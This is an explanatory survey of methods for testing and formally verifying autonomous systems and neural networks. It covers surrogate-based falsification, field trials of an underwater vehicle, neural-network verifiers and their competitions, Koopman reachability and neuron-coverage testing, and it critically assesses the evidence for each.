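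The simulated vehicle had 18 parameters, including the positions of the obstacles and the start time, which set the tidal current. Mullins ran a million simulations with the improved search and another million with a Sobol sequence, and more than 80% of each set produced valid results. The developers had designed the control software to make poor decisions so that all four outcomes would occur reasonably often. The improved search produced at least 50% more tests than the Sobol sequence on every type of boundary except the most common one, but its tests were only about 10% closer to a boundary on average. A million tests still cover the space sparsely, because a regular grid of that size would have only about two values for each parameter.

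### From a million runs to a few pairs

RAPT groups the runs by outcome and then divides each group into clusters of runs with similar parameters. It compares clusters with different outcomes and matches each run in one cluster with its nearest neighbour in the other. This produces pairs of similar scenarios that ended differently, and their remaining differences suggest a cause.

In one pair, a barrier blocked the vehicle's way and the main relevant difference was the transmission window. With the longer window, the vehicle used so much fuel trying to get past the barrier that it could not finish the mission. With the shorter one, it stopped trying earlier so that it could transmit, and had enough fuel left to complete every task. But it then got trapped between the barrier and the no-go area, and committed a safety violation by crossing the no-go area to get home.

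Four broad outcomes can hide important changes in behaviour. Mullins therefore arranged 66 finer measurements, such as the distance to each waypoint, in a tree below the two main criteria, and clustered the runs one level at a time. This took about 20 seconds for more than 850,000 runs, while clustering on all the measurements at once took about two hours. But the finer boundaries were less precise because the search had concentrated its tests on the broad ones. Mullins recommends a second round of simulations around any finer boundary that looks interesting.

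He also examined what happens when the same scenario can end in different ways. On artificial functions, the search performed fairly well when outcomes were uncertain only near a boundary. It did much worse when any test could give a wrong outcome at random, because each wrong result looked like a new boundary. Its performance dropped steeply as the error rate rose from zero to 10%, but it still outperformed the Sobol sequence.

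In the vehicle simulation, drifting position estimates and random currents mostly produced the milder kind of uncertainty. In one more troublesome scenario, the vehicle returned safely in about half of the runs and hit an obstacle on the way back in the other half, depending on when it decided that it was running short of fuel. The mission verdict varied less there than elsewhere, so it was a poor indicator of this change in behaviour. The closest distance to the survey area, a continuous measurement, showed the change clearly.

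### The field tests at Keyport

In November 2017, the team took RAPT's scenarios to the Naval Undersea Warfare Center at Keyport, in Washington State. The vehicle, an Iver2, is about 1.5 metres long and weighs about 27 kilograms. The team could run only 24 tests in the water.

The team reduced the mission to 13 parameters and a smaller area, so that each test would take less than half an hour. They also replaced the obstacles with no-go areas that existed only in software, and simulated the sonar that would detect them. Of 150,000 scenarios, about 123,000 ran successfully in simulation. The vehicle completed the mission in 93% of them but broke a safety rule in 57%. From these runs, the team chose five pairs of scenarios that tested different decisions and seemed possible to reproduce.

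Before the trial, the team simulated 2,000 small variations of each chosen scenario. Most scenarios were much closer to a boundary than the original data had indicated, and several lay next to boundaries that the search had missed. The team expected trouble with two pairs, so they prepared versions of them with scenarios that were further apart.

| Decision tested | Result in the water |
|---|---|
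| Whether the vehicle enters a no-go area on its way to the first waypoint | Matched the simulation |
| Whether it abandons a waypoint near a no-go area | The decision matched, but the rest of the route differed |
| Whether it interrupts its survey to transmit in time | Both scenarios fell on the same side of the boundary until the team adjusted them |
| Whether it resumes the survey after transmitting | The same happened, and after the adjustment the vehicle still turned back earlier than predicted |
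| Whether it has enough fuel to finish when it transmits before surveying | Matched the simulation, in a single run of the pair because of bad weather |

The main cause of the differences was a shift that affected every run. The tidal data had almost no relationship to the real currents, and the vehicle did not travel at the simulated speed. Mullins describes the vehicle as faster in one passage and slower in another. Testing in pairs made the shift easy to recognise, because two scenarios that should have ended differently ended the same way. A single scenario that unexpectedly passed would have given less information about what had gone wrong.

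Mullins considers the trial a success because either the original search or the later variations had predicted each behaviour the team saw. That standard is reasonable for planning a trial but lenient as a test of the simulation's accuracy, because the variations often predicted several behaviours for the same pair. The team also didn't run any randomly chosen scenarios in the water for comparison. The trial therefore supports the claim that boundaries found in simulation can exist on a real vehicle, but it doesn't show that active learning produced better field tests than another method would have.

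### Searching the surrogate instead of the simulator

A surrogate can also replace a slow simulator during an entire search. Suppose each simulation takes two hours and a search algorithm needs 1,000 runs to find a failure. Running them all on the simulator takes about 83 days. If 20 simulations are enough to fit a usable surrogate and ten more are enough to check what the search finds, the simulations take two and a half days.

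The falsification tool ARIsTEO works in this way:

1. It runs a small number of tests on the real model and fits a surrogate to the results.
2. It searches the surrogate for an input that violates the requirement.
3. It runs that input on the real model. If the requirement fails there too, the input is a counterexample.
4. If the real model passes, the surrogate has produced a false alarm. The tool adds the run to its data, refines the surrogate and searches again.

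Checking counterexamples on the real model rules out false ones, as it does for tests proposed by a language model. Missed failures are harder to correct. If the surrogate predicts a pass by a wide margin where the real model fails, the search avoids that region, so the tool may never run the test that would reveal the surrogate's error.

*Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (Peltomäki and Porres, 2025) describes OGAN, a tool that uses a neural network to generate tests instead of searching the surrogate for them. OGAN trains two networks from scratch. The surrogate predicts the robustness score of any input, on a scale where zero means a violation. The generator turns random numbers into test inputs, and training adjusts it until the surrogate predicts scores near zero for those inputs.

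OGAN starts with random tests because it has no data to train its generator or its surrogate. In each later round, it retrains both networks and draws inputs from the generator until the lowest predicted score falls below a threshold. The threshold starts near zero and rises with every draw, so OGAN accepts a less promising input if nothing better appears. It then runs the chosen input on the real system and adds the result to the training data. The result is especially useful when the surrogate wrongly predicted a failure, because it corrects the surrogate in the region where the generator is producing tests.

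Unlike a Gaussian process, OGAN's surrogate gives no standard deviation, so a selection rule can't use it to find tests with uncertain results. OGAN instead replaces some of the generator's tests with random ones, at a rate the tester sets. Peltomäki and Porres acknowledge that training can still get stuck, and they designed the method only for deterministic systems. They report that it performs about as well as the leading tools on the ARCH-COMP benchmarks.

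### How much does the choice itself contribute?

When a tool with a surrogate beats random testing, the improvement could come from several parts of the tool. Two studies come closer to measuring the effect of actively choosing tests by itself.

*Uncertainty-Driven Black-Box Test Data Generation* (Walkinshaw and Fraser, 2017) applies uncertainty sampling to ordinary Java programs with no learned component. Earlier methods that learned models for testing often used state machines, as automata learning does. Walkinshaw and Fraser instead evolved a population of small formulas that approximated the program's output. The best formulas formed a committee, and the method chose the inputs on which their predictions disagreed most, using disagreement instead of standard deviation to measure uncertainty.

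Their worked example shows that the rule can choose an unrealistic input. The program calculates body mass index, which is weight divided by the square of height, and permitted heights ranged from −100 to 100 metres. Two formulas disagreed by about 4 on two of the three candidate inputs and by more than 10³⁰ on the third, a height of −62 metres, so the rule chose the third. Testing that input will improve the formulas and might reveal that the program doesn't reject impossible heights, but high uncertainty alone doesn't make an input relevant to real use.

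In their main experiment, Walkinshaw and Fraser compared uncertainty sampling with random testing and with adaptive random testing, which picks inputs far from those already tried. They deliberately introduced small faults into eight program units from two public libraries and counted how many each set of tests detected. All three methods started from existing tests and added five more in each of 60 rounds.

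Uncertainty sampling detected the most faults on average in each of the eight units. The difference from both alternatives was statistically significant in four units, where it detected between 1% and 9% more faults than random testing. These percentages may understate the benefit, because the existing tests had presumably caught many of the faults already. The largest difference was on a function that counts the days between two dates, where uncertainty sampling detected an average of 72 faults and random testing 50, but the results varied too much for this difference to be significant.

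The comparison gave every method the same number of tests but didn't count computing time. These programs run very quickly but evolving the formulas is slow, so random testing could have run many more tests in the same time. Walkinshaw and Fraser acknowledge this, and point out that extra tests mean extra work when a person has to check each result. Their method makes most sense when running or checking a test takes a lot of time or effort.

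DELFASE, a tool for testing how systems respond to faults, allows a more direct comparison because it can run with or without active learning. Sedaghatbaf, Moradi and colleagues (2022) tested it on a simulated cruise control that keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. Each test added an error to the acceleration signal, and three numbers between zero and seven set the error's size, starting time and duration. A test failed if the cars came within four metres of each other.

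In each round, a generator network proposed 128 faults and the tool simulated all of them. It then used 32 of the results to train its networks. In active mode, it chose results that the network was uncertain about and that differed from earlier training data. In passive mode, it chose 32 at random. Sedaghatbaf and colleagues also ran purely random faults for comparison.

| Rounds completed | Faults simulated | Violations, active mode | Violations, passive mode | Violations, random testing |
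|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,280 | 386 | 0 | 135 |
| 20 | 2,560 | 1,440 | 590 | 254 |
| 60 | 7,680 | 6,305 | 5,208 | 772 |
| 100 | 12,800 | 11,425 | 10,328 | 1,305 |

Most of the improvement over random testing came from the generator, since passive mode also produced about eight times as many violations as random testing by the end. The active choice helped early on, when passive mode found nothing in its first ten rounds. After round 60, every fault that either mode generated caused a violation, and active mode's lead stayed at 1,097 violations, or about nine rounds' worth.

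Learning took little time in this case. Training took about 1.4 seconds per step in active mode, while simulating 128 faults took up to five minutes. Active mode finished sooner than random testing because the simulator stopped as soon as a violation occurred.

The number of violations is a poor measure of their variety. Sedaghatbaf and colleagues call the share of generated faults that cause a violation "fault coverage", but a generator that produced the same large, long-lasting error every time would score 100%. They had found that 87 of 100 faults with at least two values above seven caused a violation. The generator may therefore have learned only to propose values near the top of the permitted range. Active selection also saved no simulations within a round, because the tool ran all 128 faults before selecting 32 of them. Sedaghatbaf and colleagues did not test whether training on all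 128 results would have worked as well.

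## What do formal methods add to a search?

A search that finds no failure does not prove that the requirement holds, because it may have missed the inputs that violate it. A verifier is a program that tries to find either a counterexample or a proof that none exists. According to Seshia and colleagues, it needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and the requirement. The proof covers every input in a stated region, but it applies to the real system only as far as both models are accurate. A verifier can also run out of time and return no answer.

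### A network small enough to check by hand

Many neural networks consist largely of ReLU units (rectified linear units). A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive, and zero otherwise. The following network has two such units and one input, x, which lies between 0 and 1:

y = ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(4x − 3)

The first unit is active, meaning that its output is above zero, when x is greater than 0.5. The second is active when x is greater than 0.75. These two points divide the inputs into three ranges, and the network's output follows a straight line within each range, so three cases cover every input.

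| Range of x | Active units | Output y | Highest value of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | Neither | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | First only | 2x − 1 | 0.5, at x = 0.75 |
| 0.75 to 1 | Both | 2 − 2x | 0.5, at x = 0.75 |

The second unit can't be active alone, because x would have to be above 0.75 and no higher than 0.5.

The table shows that y never exceeds 0.5, which proves the requirement "y is at most 0.6". A thousand random tests would also pass, but they would show only, with 95% confidence, that at most about 0.3% of inputs fail.

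The requirement "y is at most 0.45" fails when x is between 0.725 and 0.775. A random draw lands in that range 5% of the time, so random testing needs 20 draws on average to find a failure. If the limit is 0.499 instead, the failing range shrinks to a thousandth of the inputs, and random testing needs 1,000 draws on average. Checking the cases in the table takes the same effort for all three requirements, because the effort depends on the number of cases rather than on how rare the failures are.

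### Bounds and branching

Larger networks have too many cases to check one by one. Each unit can be active or inactive, so 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Solvers avoid checking most of them individually by calculating limits on the output that hold for many combinations at once.

The simplest limits treat each unit separately. In the small network, the first unit outputs at most 1 and the second at least 0, so y is at most 1. This limit is correct but too loose to prove that y stays below 0.6, and it doesn't provide a counterexample either.

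Linear bounds are tighter because they limit each unit's output in terms of x. For every x between 0 and 1, the first unit's output is at most x. The second unit's output is at least a quarter of 4x − 3, which is x − 0.75. Subtracting the second bound from the first shows that y is at most 0.75. Any fraction from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound for the second unit, but a quarter gives the lowest upper bound on y.

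Since 0.75 is still above 0.6, the solver branches, which means that it splits the problem at one of the units:

- If the first unit is inactive, x is at most 0.5, both units output zero and y is 0.
- If the first unit is active, it outputs exactly 2x − 1. The second outputs at least half of 4x − 3, which is 2x − 1.5, so y is at most 0.5.

Both limits are below 0.6, so the proof is complete without a split at the second unit. This saves only one case here, but in a large network a good bound can settle a branch that contains billions of combinations.

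α,β-CROWN, a verifier from a group of mostly American universities, combines linear bounds with branching in this way. It adjusts the fractions automatically to tighten the bounds and uses graphics processors to speed up the work. According to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, it won that year's contest between verifiers.

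NeuralSAT, which came second, borrows a technique from logic solvers. When it finds that a combination of active and inactive units is impossible, it records that combination and skips every larger one that contains it. A third group of tools passes a whole set of inputs through the network layer by layer and encloses the possible outputs in a geometric shape. If the shape contains no forbidden outputs, the requirement holds. If it does contain some, the tool needs a tighter shape or a smaller set of inputs.

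Verifiers also use search. NNV, one of the set-based tools, first runs a fixed number of simulations to look for a counterexample and attempts a proof only if it finds none. Checking a counterexample usually takes much less computation than constructing a proof, so it makes sense to search first.

### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is the unmanned-aircraft version of the collision-avoidance system ACAS X. Its developers stored its decision rules in a very large table, then trained neural networks to reproduce the table in much less memory. In 2017, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues demonstrated a solver called Reluplex on these networks, which have been a standard test for verifiers ever since.

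Each of the 45 networks has about 13,000 parameters and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. Each network scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. One requirement is that no network advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching.

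Reluplex treats a network as a set of linear equations plus one condition for each ReLU unit. It starts with values that satisfy the equations but may violate some of the conditions, then repairs the violations one at a time. It splits a unit into its active and inactive cases only when repeated repairs fail. Katz and colleagues ran it on different networks and requirements and got a mix of proofs, counterexamples and timeouts.

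ACAS Xu suited this method because its inputs are physical quantities. An engineer can describe a dangerous approach with five ranges of numbers, without defining what an aircraft looks like. But each proof covers a network's advice at a single moment, and whether two aircraft stay apart also depends on later advice and how the aircraft respond to it. Adaptive stress testing examined these sequences of advice and response for ACAS X, but without proofs.

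### What the verification competitions cover

Researchers have held a yearly competition for neural-network verifiers since 2020. In 2025, seven tools competed on 25 benchmarks. In 2026, 13 tools competed on 30 benchmarks, with 553 networks and 3,618 problems (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Each problem consists of a network, a requirement and a time limit.

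| 2026 benchmark | Parameters per network | Inputs | What the tools have to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Advice for avoiding a collision |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Whether small changes to a picture can change its label |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | Whether a generated picture shows a car at the intended distance |
| VGG16 | 138 million | About 150,000 | Whether changes to some or all pixels can change a photograph's label |

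These are the sizes of networks that researchers proposed as benchmarks, and a tool may fail to solve a problem it can load. The difficulty also depends on the region that the proof has to cover. Some of the VGG16 problems let only one pixel change, so the region is far smaller than if every pixel could change. The vision transformers use the same type of architecture as many current AI models, but the team that proposed them cut them to two or three layers to make verification feasible. Even on unaltered pictures, these networks choose the right label only about 60% of the time, and proving that a wrong label can't change is of little use.

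A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points and a wrong answer loses 150. The penalty is needed because a tool can report that a requirement holds without proving it. SobolBox, for example, does so when all the outputs it finds by sampling and optimisation stay within the limit. Its developer describes such results as "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox finished 12th of 13 in 2026. For large networks, NNV has a separate method that gives only a probabilistic guarantee. An engineer who reads "verified" in a tool's output should therefore check which method produced the result.

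α,β-CROWN won again in 2026. Second place went to vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University created in two months with an AI coding assistant. Building a competitive verifier may therefore have become much easier, although a proof from such a tool is only as reliable as the code that produced it.

### Learning a model that can be checked

Neural-network verifiers need the network's equations. A simulator of a whole vehicle may be closed or too complicated for a verifier, but a tester can still use automata learning to build a simpler model from the simulator's responses, then verify that model. Combining learning and verification in this way is called black-box checking.

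Waga (2020), in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking*, introduced a tool called FalCAuN and tried it on the car with the automatic transmission. The tool works in five steps:

1. It makes the inputs and outputs discrete. In Waga's experiments, the throttle is either 0 or 100 and the brake either 0 or 325, which gives four possible inputs at each of 30 time steps. For the outputs, the tool records only which of the requirement's limits they exceed.
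2. It runs chosen input sequences on the simulator and builds a Mealy machine from the responses. This is a model with a finite number of states, in which the current state and the input determine the output and the next state.
3. A model checker, a program that examines every possible path through a finite-state model, looks for a sequence that violates the requirement.
4. If the model checker finds one, FalCAuN replays it on the simulator. If the simulator violates the requirement too, the sequence is a counterexample. Otherwise it has exposed an error in the learned machine, which the tool corrects.
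5. If the machine satisfies the requirement, FalCAuN searches for inputs on which the machine and the simulator behave differently. If it finds any, it corrects the machine and returns to step 3.

Thirty steps with four choices each allow about 10¹⁸ different tests. No simulator could run them all, but the model checker covers every one on the learned machine. The result applies to the car only if the machine is accurate, so how far a pass can be trusted depends on step 5. If testers know the maximum number of states in the real system, they can construct a set of tests that determines whether the machine matches it, and a pass then amounts to a proof. This maximum is unknown for most physical systems, and Waga uses the method only to look for failures.

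Waga's own addition is to step 5, where FalCAuN uses a genetic algorithm to look for inputs with a low robustness score instead of comparing the simulator and the machine on random inputs. It does this because any input that makes the simulator violate a requirement the machine satisfies also shows a difference between the two. Waga compared both versions with purely random testing and with the falsification tool Breach. The table gives the average number of requirements violated over ten attempts.

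| Requirements | Number in the set | Random testing | FalCAuN, random comparison | FalCAuN, genetic algorithm | Breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed never exceeds a limit | 9 | 5.7 | 8.8 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Speed in third gear stays above a limit | 5 | 0 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| Speed stays low at first, or is high at a set moment | 9 | 0.6 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 2.6 |
| The car stays in a new gear for a set time | 12 | 0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 9.0 |

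FalCAuN did best where the robustness score gives little guidance, as with the gears. The genetic algorithm added little on these four sets, so it doesn't explain most of the advantage over random testing. Learning and model checking probably contributed, but the restriction to extreme inputs may have helped too. Breach could choose any value for throttle and brake, so it had a much larger space to search. The time limits also differed, with four hours per set for FalCAuN and 15 minutes per requirement for Breach.

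FalCAuN can reuse a learned machine for several requirements, whereas Breach starts again for each one. On a set of 36 similar requirements, both tools found violations of 31, but FalCAuN with the genetic algorithm took 8 minutes on average and Breach took 36 minutes. Most of these requirements were easy to violate, since random testing found violations of 30.

Waga also checked ten of the machines learned from that set against four new requirements, without correcting them further. The model checker found 34 supposed counterexamples, but only five violated the requirement on the simulator, so without the replay in step 4 the tool would have reported 29 false failures. Most of those 29 came fairly close to a violation and could still be useful starting points for a search.

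FalCAuN divides time into discrete steps, which limits the requirements it can check. Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*, note that the steps must be no longer than the shortest interval in the requirement. FalCAuN used steps of 0.5 to 5 seconds in that contest, so it couldn't handle a requirement about what happens within 0.05 seconds. Shorter steps would make each sequence longer and the model checker's task larger.

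### Reachable sets of a learned surrogate

FReaK, another falsification tool, keeps the outputs as continuous numbers. It fits a linear surrogate to simulation results and calculates the surrogate's reachable set, which contains every state it can reach from the permitted starting states and inputs. *Reachability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems after Koopman Operator Linearization* (2021) explains that reachable sets are difficult to calculate for nonlinear systems, but that fast methods exist for linear ones.

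Koopman linearisation, which gives FReaK the K in its name, makes a nonlinear system linear by adding quantities to it. Suppose a system has two quantities, a and b, which change at each step according to these rules:

- new a = 0.9a
- new b = 0.5b + a²

The a² term makes the second rule nonlinear. If c stands for a², then c changes by the rule "new c = 0.81c", and the second rule becomes "new b = 0.5b + c". All three rules are now linear.

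If a starts between 1 and 2, c starts between 1 and 4. If b starts at zero, after two steps it equals 1.31 times the starting value of c, so it lies between 1.31 and 5.24. This one calculation covers every starting value of a in that range. It shows that b can exceed a limit of 5, but only when a starts above about 1.95.

The calculation must keep c equal to the square of a. If a tool let the two vary independently, it would include impossible starting states, such as a = 1 with c = 4. Much of the 2021 work deals with this problem.

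In the example, a few extra quantities make the system exactly linear, but most real systems have no small set that does this. Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues (2024) therefore fit an approximate linear model to simulation data in *Falsification using Reachability of Surrogate Koopman Models*. Their method, FReaK, combines the model's reachable set with the STL requirement in a mixed-integer linear program, a linear optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes the solution as the run in the reachable set with the lowest robustness score.

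ARIsTEO's search of its surrogate can get stuck. FReaK avoids this by calculating an input instead of searching for one. With both tools, an input counts as a counterexample only if the real system also fails on it.

In *Fast Koopman Surrogate Falsification Using Linear Relaxations and Weights*, Bak, Hekal and colleagues (2025) call the optimisation problem the bottleneck of the approach. It is slow to solve because each yes-or-no variable can double the number of combinations. These whole-number variables represent choices within the requirement, such as which side of an "or" determines the score. To speed up the solving, they use linear relaxations, which let yes-or-no variables take values between 0 and 1.

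Reachability analysis can also narrow an ordinary search. In *Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Symbolic Reachability and Trajectory Splicing*, Bogomolov, Frehse and colleagues (2019) used it to limit the states an optimiser has to consider. On standard benchmarks, the narrower search was faster and found failures in more of the systems.

### Counterexamples as training data

A verifier's counterexamples can help train a network as well as test it. Labels are expensive, so deep active learning chooses which pictures a person should label next, much as a tester chooses what to run next. In *On Improving Deep Active Learning with Formal Verification*, Spiegelman, Amir and Katz (2025) used a verifier to get more value from each label.

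An active-learning method chooses which pictures people label. For each labelled picture, the verifier Marabou looks for a slightly altered version that the network classifies differently. If it finds none, it allows slightly larger changes. If it finds one, it excludes a small region around that version and looks for another, collecting up to ten. The altered pictures join the training data with the original's label.

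Spiegelman and colleagues compared this with a gradient attack, which takes much less computation and changes every pixel in the direction that most increases the network's error. They used three sets of pictures: handwritten digits, clothing, and small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. The table gives the accuracy on new pictures, averaged over all rounds of labelling and all three sets.

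| How the method chooses pictures to label | No altered pictures | With gradient attack | With verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| BADGE: pictures with a large expected effect on training that differ from one another | 64.2% | 66.9% | 67.9% |
| DFAL: pictures whose classification is easiest to change | 63.9% | 66.9% | 66.9% |
| Random choice | 63.3% | 66.0% | 66.4% |

Most of the gain came from adding altered pictures of any kind. The verifier improved on the gradient attack by at most one percentage point, and the attack did better in three of the nine individual comparisons. Spiegelman and colleagues say the verifier's examples contribute "substantially more", which seems too strong for these averages.

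The evidence for the verifier is stronger on CIFAR-10, where the gradient attack did not improve any of the three methods and the verifier added 1.0 to 1.7 points. Spiegelman and colleagues suggest that the verifier did better because its examples are more varied, since the attack can move a picture in only one direction. Their comparison counts labels but not computing time, which is much higher for a verifier.

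### Objections and replies

Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, object that the networks researchers verify are much smaller than the ones people use. Networks in verification competitions have up to a few million parameters, while language models can have hundreds of billions. Even VGG16, with 138 million, is about a thousand times smaller than such models. Dolcetti and colleagues still favour verification, partly because a developer has to repeat it only when the model changes. That helps little when developers retrain a network every week, although methods that reuse parts of an earlier proof may reduce the work. A more convincing reply is that some safety-critical networks, such as those for ACAS Xu, are small enough for current tools to verify.

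Another difficulty is that no formula describes all the pictures that contain a pedestrian. Researchers therefore often verify instead that the component gives one particular picture the same label when its pixels change slightly. Such a proof covers only pictures very close to that one, not the same pedestrian seen from another angle or in the rain.

Seshia and colleagues prefer requirements for the whole vehicle, but they suggest that an approximate requirement, inferred from examples of the component's behaviour, may be good enough for testing the component alone. This works better for finding failures than for proving their absence. If the requirement is wrong, a person can look at a counterexample and dismiss it, but a successful proof produces no counterexample that could reveal the mistake.

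A requirement for the whole vehicle still needs a model of how the scene produces the camera picture. One way to provide this model is with an image generator, as in the 2026 competition. A generator network produces a picture of the road from five numbers, one for the distance to a car ahead and four for the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier treats the two as a single network with five inputs and checks that the estimated distance stays close to the distance given to the generator. This makes the requirement easy to write, but the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce.

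A proof about a model covers only what the model includes. Seshia and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to list everything that matters in rush-hour traffic. Engineers often deal with an unknown environment by allowing it to do almost anything, but for a vehicle this produces too many unrealistic counterexamples to be useful. A narrower model avoids them but may leave out the event that causes a crash.

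The arithmetic in a proof can differ from the running system's, because many verifiers assume exact numbers and computers round them. Organisers of the 2026 competition therefore reran each reported counterexample with a fixed version of the software. If the output violated the requirement only with an allowed error of 0.0001, the tool that reported the counterexample received full points, but the organisers did not use it to reject another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict on inputs very close to a limit can still depend on the software that runs the network.

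Seshia and colleagues propose that engineers identify the assumptions under which a proof holds, such as the number of nearby vehicles or how their drivers behave, and have the vehicle check them while it drives. If an assumption fails, the vehicle can alert its driver that the proof no longer applies. As of 2017, they had shown this only for simple cases. The method also works only if the vehicle can check the assumptions reliably. For example, if the proof assumes that the camera network has detected every pedestrian, the vehicle can't use the same network to confirm it.

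## How are vision networks tested, alone and inside a vehicle?

Testing a vision network raises the oracle problem, the difficulty of deciding what the correct output should be. After a search changes the pixels of a street picture, no formula gives the correct label for the result. A person could label each new picture, but a search may produce thousands. Checking is easier when the search changes a throttle value, because the simulator reports the car's speed and the tester can compare it with the limit.

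Networks don't reject meaningless inputs. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, point out that a square-root function should raise an error when it receives a negative number. A network trained to classify animals, by contrast, outputs an animal label even when the picture shows a car.

### Judging a picture without a label

A tester can take a picture that people have labelled and change it in a way that should not alter the answer. The rule that the answer should stay the same is a metamorphic relation. For example, darkening a picture slightly does not remove a pedestrian from it, so a network that detects her in the original but misses her in the darker copy has made a mistake.

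Metamorphic relations also work for networks that output a number. In 2018, DeepTest applied them to networks that compute a steering angle from a camera picture. Suppose such a network steers 3 degrees left on a clear road and 9 degrees left when the tester adds rain to the same picture. If the tester allows a difference of 2 degrees, the test fails, even though nobody has worked out the correct angle.

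The expected relation between the two outputs has to be valid for the change the tester makes. Tilting a road picture by one degree should barely affect the steering, but tilting it by thirty degrees may change the correct steering. The test also passes if the network makes the same mistake on both pictures, which matters most when the original has no label, as with most dashboard camera frames.

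Differential testing compares several networks that do the same task. If two of them steer left and a third steers right on the same picture, at least one is probably wrong. The tester needs no label to notice the disagreement, but a person may have to decide which network is wrong. Networks trained on similar pictures may also share a weakness and give the same wrong answer.

### Coverage-guided testing

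Metamorphic and differential tests can reveal a network's errors on a given picture, but they don't help testers choose the next picture. To do this, coverage-guided testing adapts the method of the guided fuzzers from the first section. Measuring which lines of code run reveals little about a network, because nearly every picture runs the same ones. Researchers therefore measure the activity of the network's neurons, the units that each compute one number from the outputs of earlier units.

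Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, surveyed 89 papers on the subject. A typical tool works as follows:

1. It picks a seed picture from a collection.
2. It mutates the seed, for example by changing the brightness or adding noise.
3. It runs the network on the new picture and records the neurons' outputs.
4. It compares the network's answer with its answer for the seed, or with the answers of other networks, and reports a possible failure if they differ.
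5. If the picture activates neurons, or produces patterns of activity, that no earlier picture did, the tool adds it to the collection as a future seed.

The tool repeats these steps until it reaches a coverage target or runs out of time.

Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test picture. Before comparing outputs with the threshold, the tool rescales them within each layer to lie between 0 and 1. The table shows a network with four neurons and a threshold of 0.5.

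| Picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Coverage so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2 of 4 |
| Darker copy | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 2 of 4 |
| Copy with rain | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 3 of 4 |

The tool discards the darker copy because that copy activates the same two neurons as the seed. It keeps the copy with rain, which activates the second neuron for the first time. With a threshold of 0.75, it would discard the copy with rain too, and coverage would stay at one neuron in four. With a threshold of 0.25, the three pictures would cover every neuron. The tool could then no longer use coverage to choose new pictures, although the pictures have produced only two of the 16 possible on-off combinations of the four neurons.

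Kexin Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage in *DeepXplore* (2017), along with a tool of the same name. The tool changes a seed picture to make several networks disagree and, at the same time, to activate neurons that earlier pictures left inactive. It makes only certain changes, such as altering the lighting or covering part of the scene with a small patch. In 2018 Augustus Odena and Ian Goodfellow released TensorFuzz, which uses patterns of activity instead of single neurons. It treats a layer's outputs as the coordinates of a point and keeps a picture if its point is far enough from those of all earlier pictures.

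Pei and colleagues measured the coverage of a standard set of 10,000 handwritten digits on three networks and got 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6%, so even a large test set may leave part of a network unused. But *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached almost 100%. Such results are hard to compare because coverage depends heavily on the network and the threshold. In a later study of eight networks, average coverage of the original pictures was 86% with a threshold of 0, 23% with a threshold of 0.2, and 1% with a threshold of 0.75.

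### Does higher coverage find more faults?

That later study, *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020), also examined whether tests with higher coverage are better. The researchers modified two standard gradient attacks by adding a term that rewards spreading activity more evenly across the neurons of a layer. They varied the term's weight to produce test sets with different levels of coverage.

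Harel-Canada and colleagues generated 2,095 test sets of 100 pictures each. Six of the networks classified pictures and two chose steering angles. For each combination of network, attack and threshold, they calculated how coverage correlated with three properties of the test sets, and counted a correlation as strong if it was at least 0.7.

| Property of the test set | Strong positive correlations with coverage | Negative correlations with coverage |
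|---|---|---|
| Share of pictures that fool the network | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| How natural the pictures look | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| How evenly the network's answers spread over the labels | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Both strong correlations in the first row came from the same small network under the same attack. Under the other attack, the network's corresponding correlations were slightly negative. The next best results came from a 56-layer network, where five of the eight correlations were between 0.5 and 0.6.

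The experiment's design explains part of this result, because an attack that pursues two goals will usually achieve less of the first. The average share of pictures that fooled the network fell from 65% without the coverage term to 35% when that term had its largest weight. The experiment is therefore good evidence against making coverage a goal of an attack, but weaker evidence about whether a varied set of ordinary pictures with high coverage finds more faults than a set with low coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues don't claim that neuron coverage is useless.

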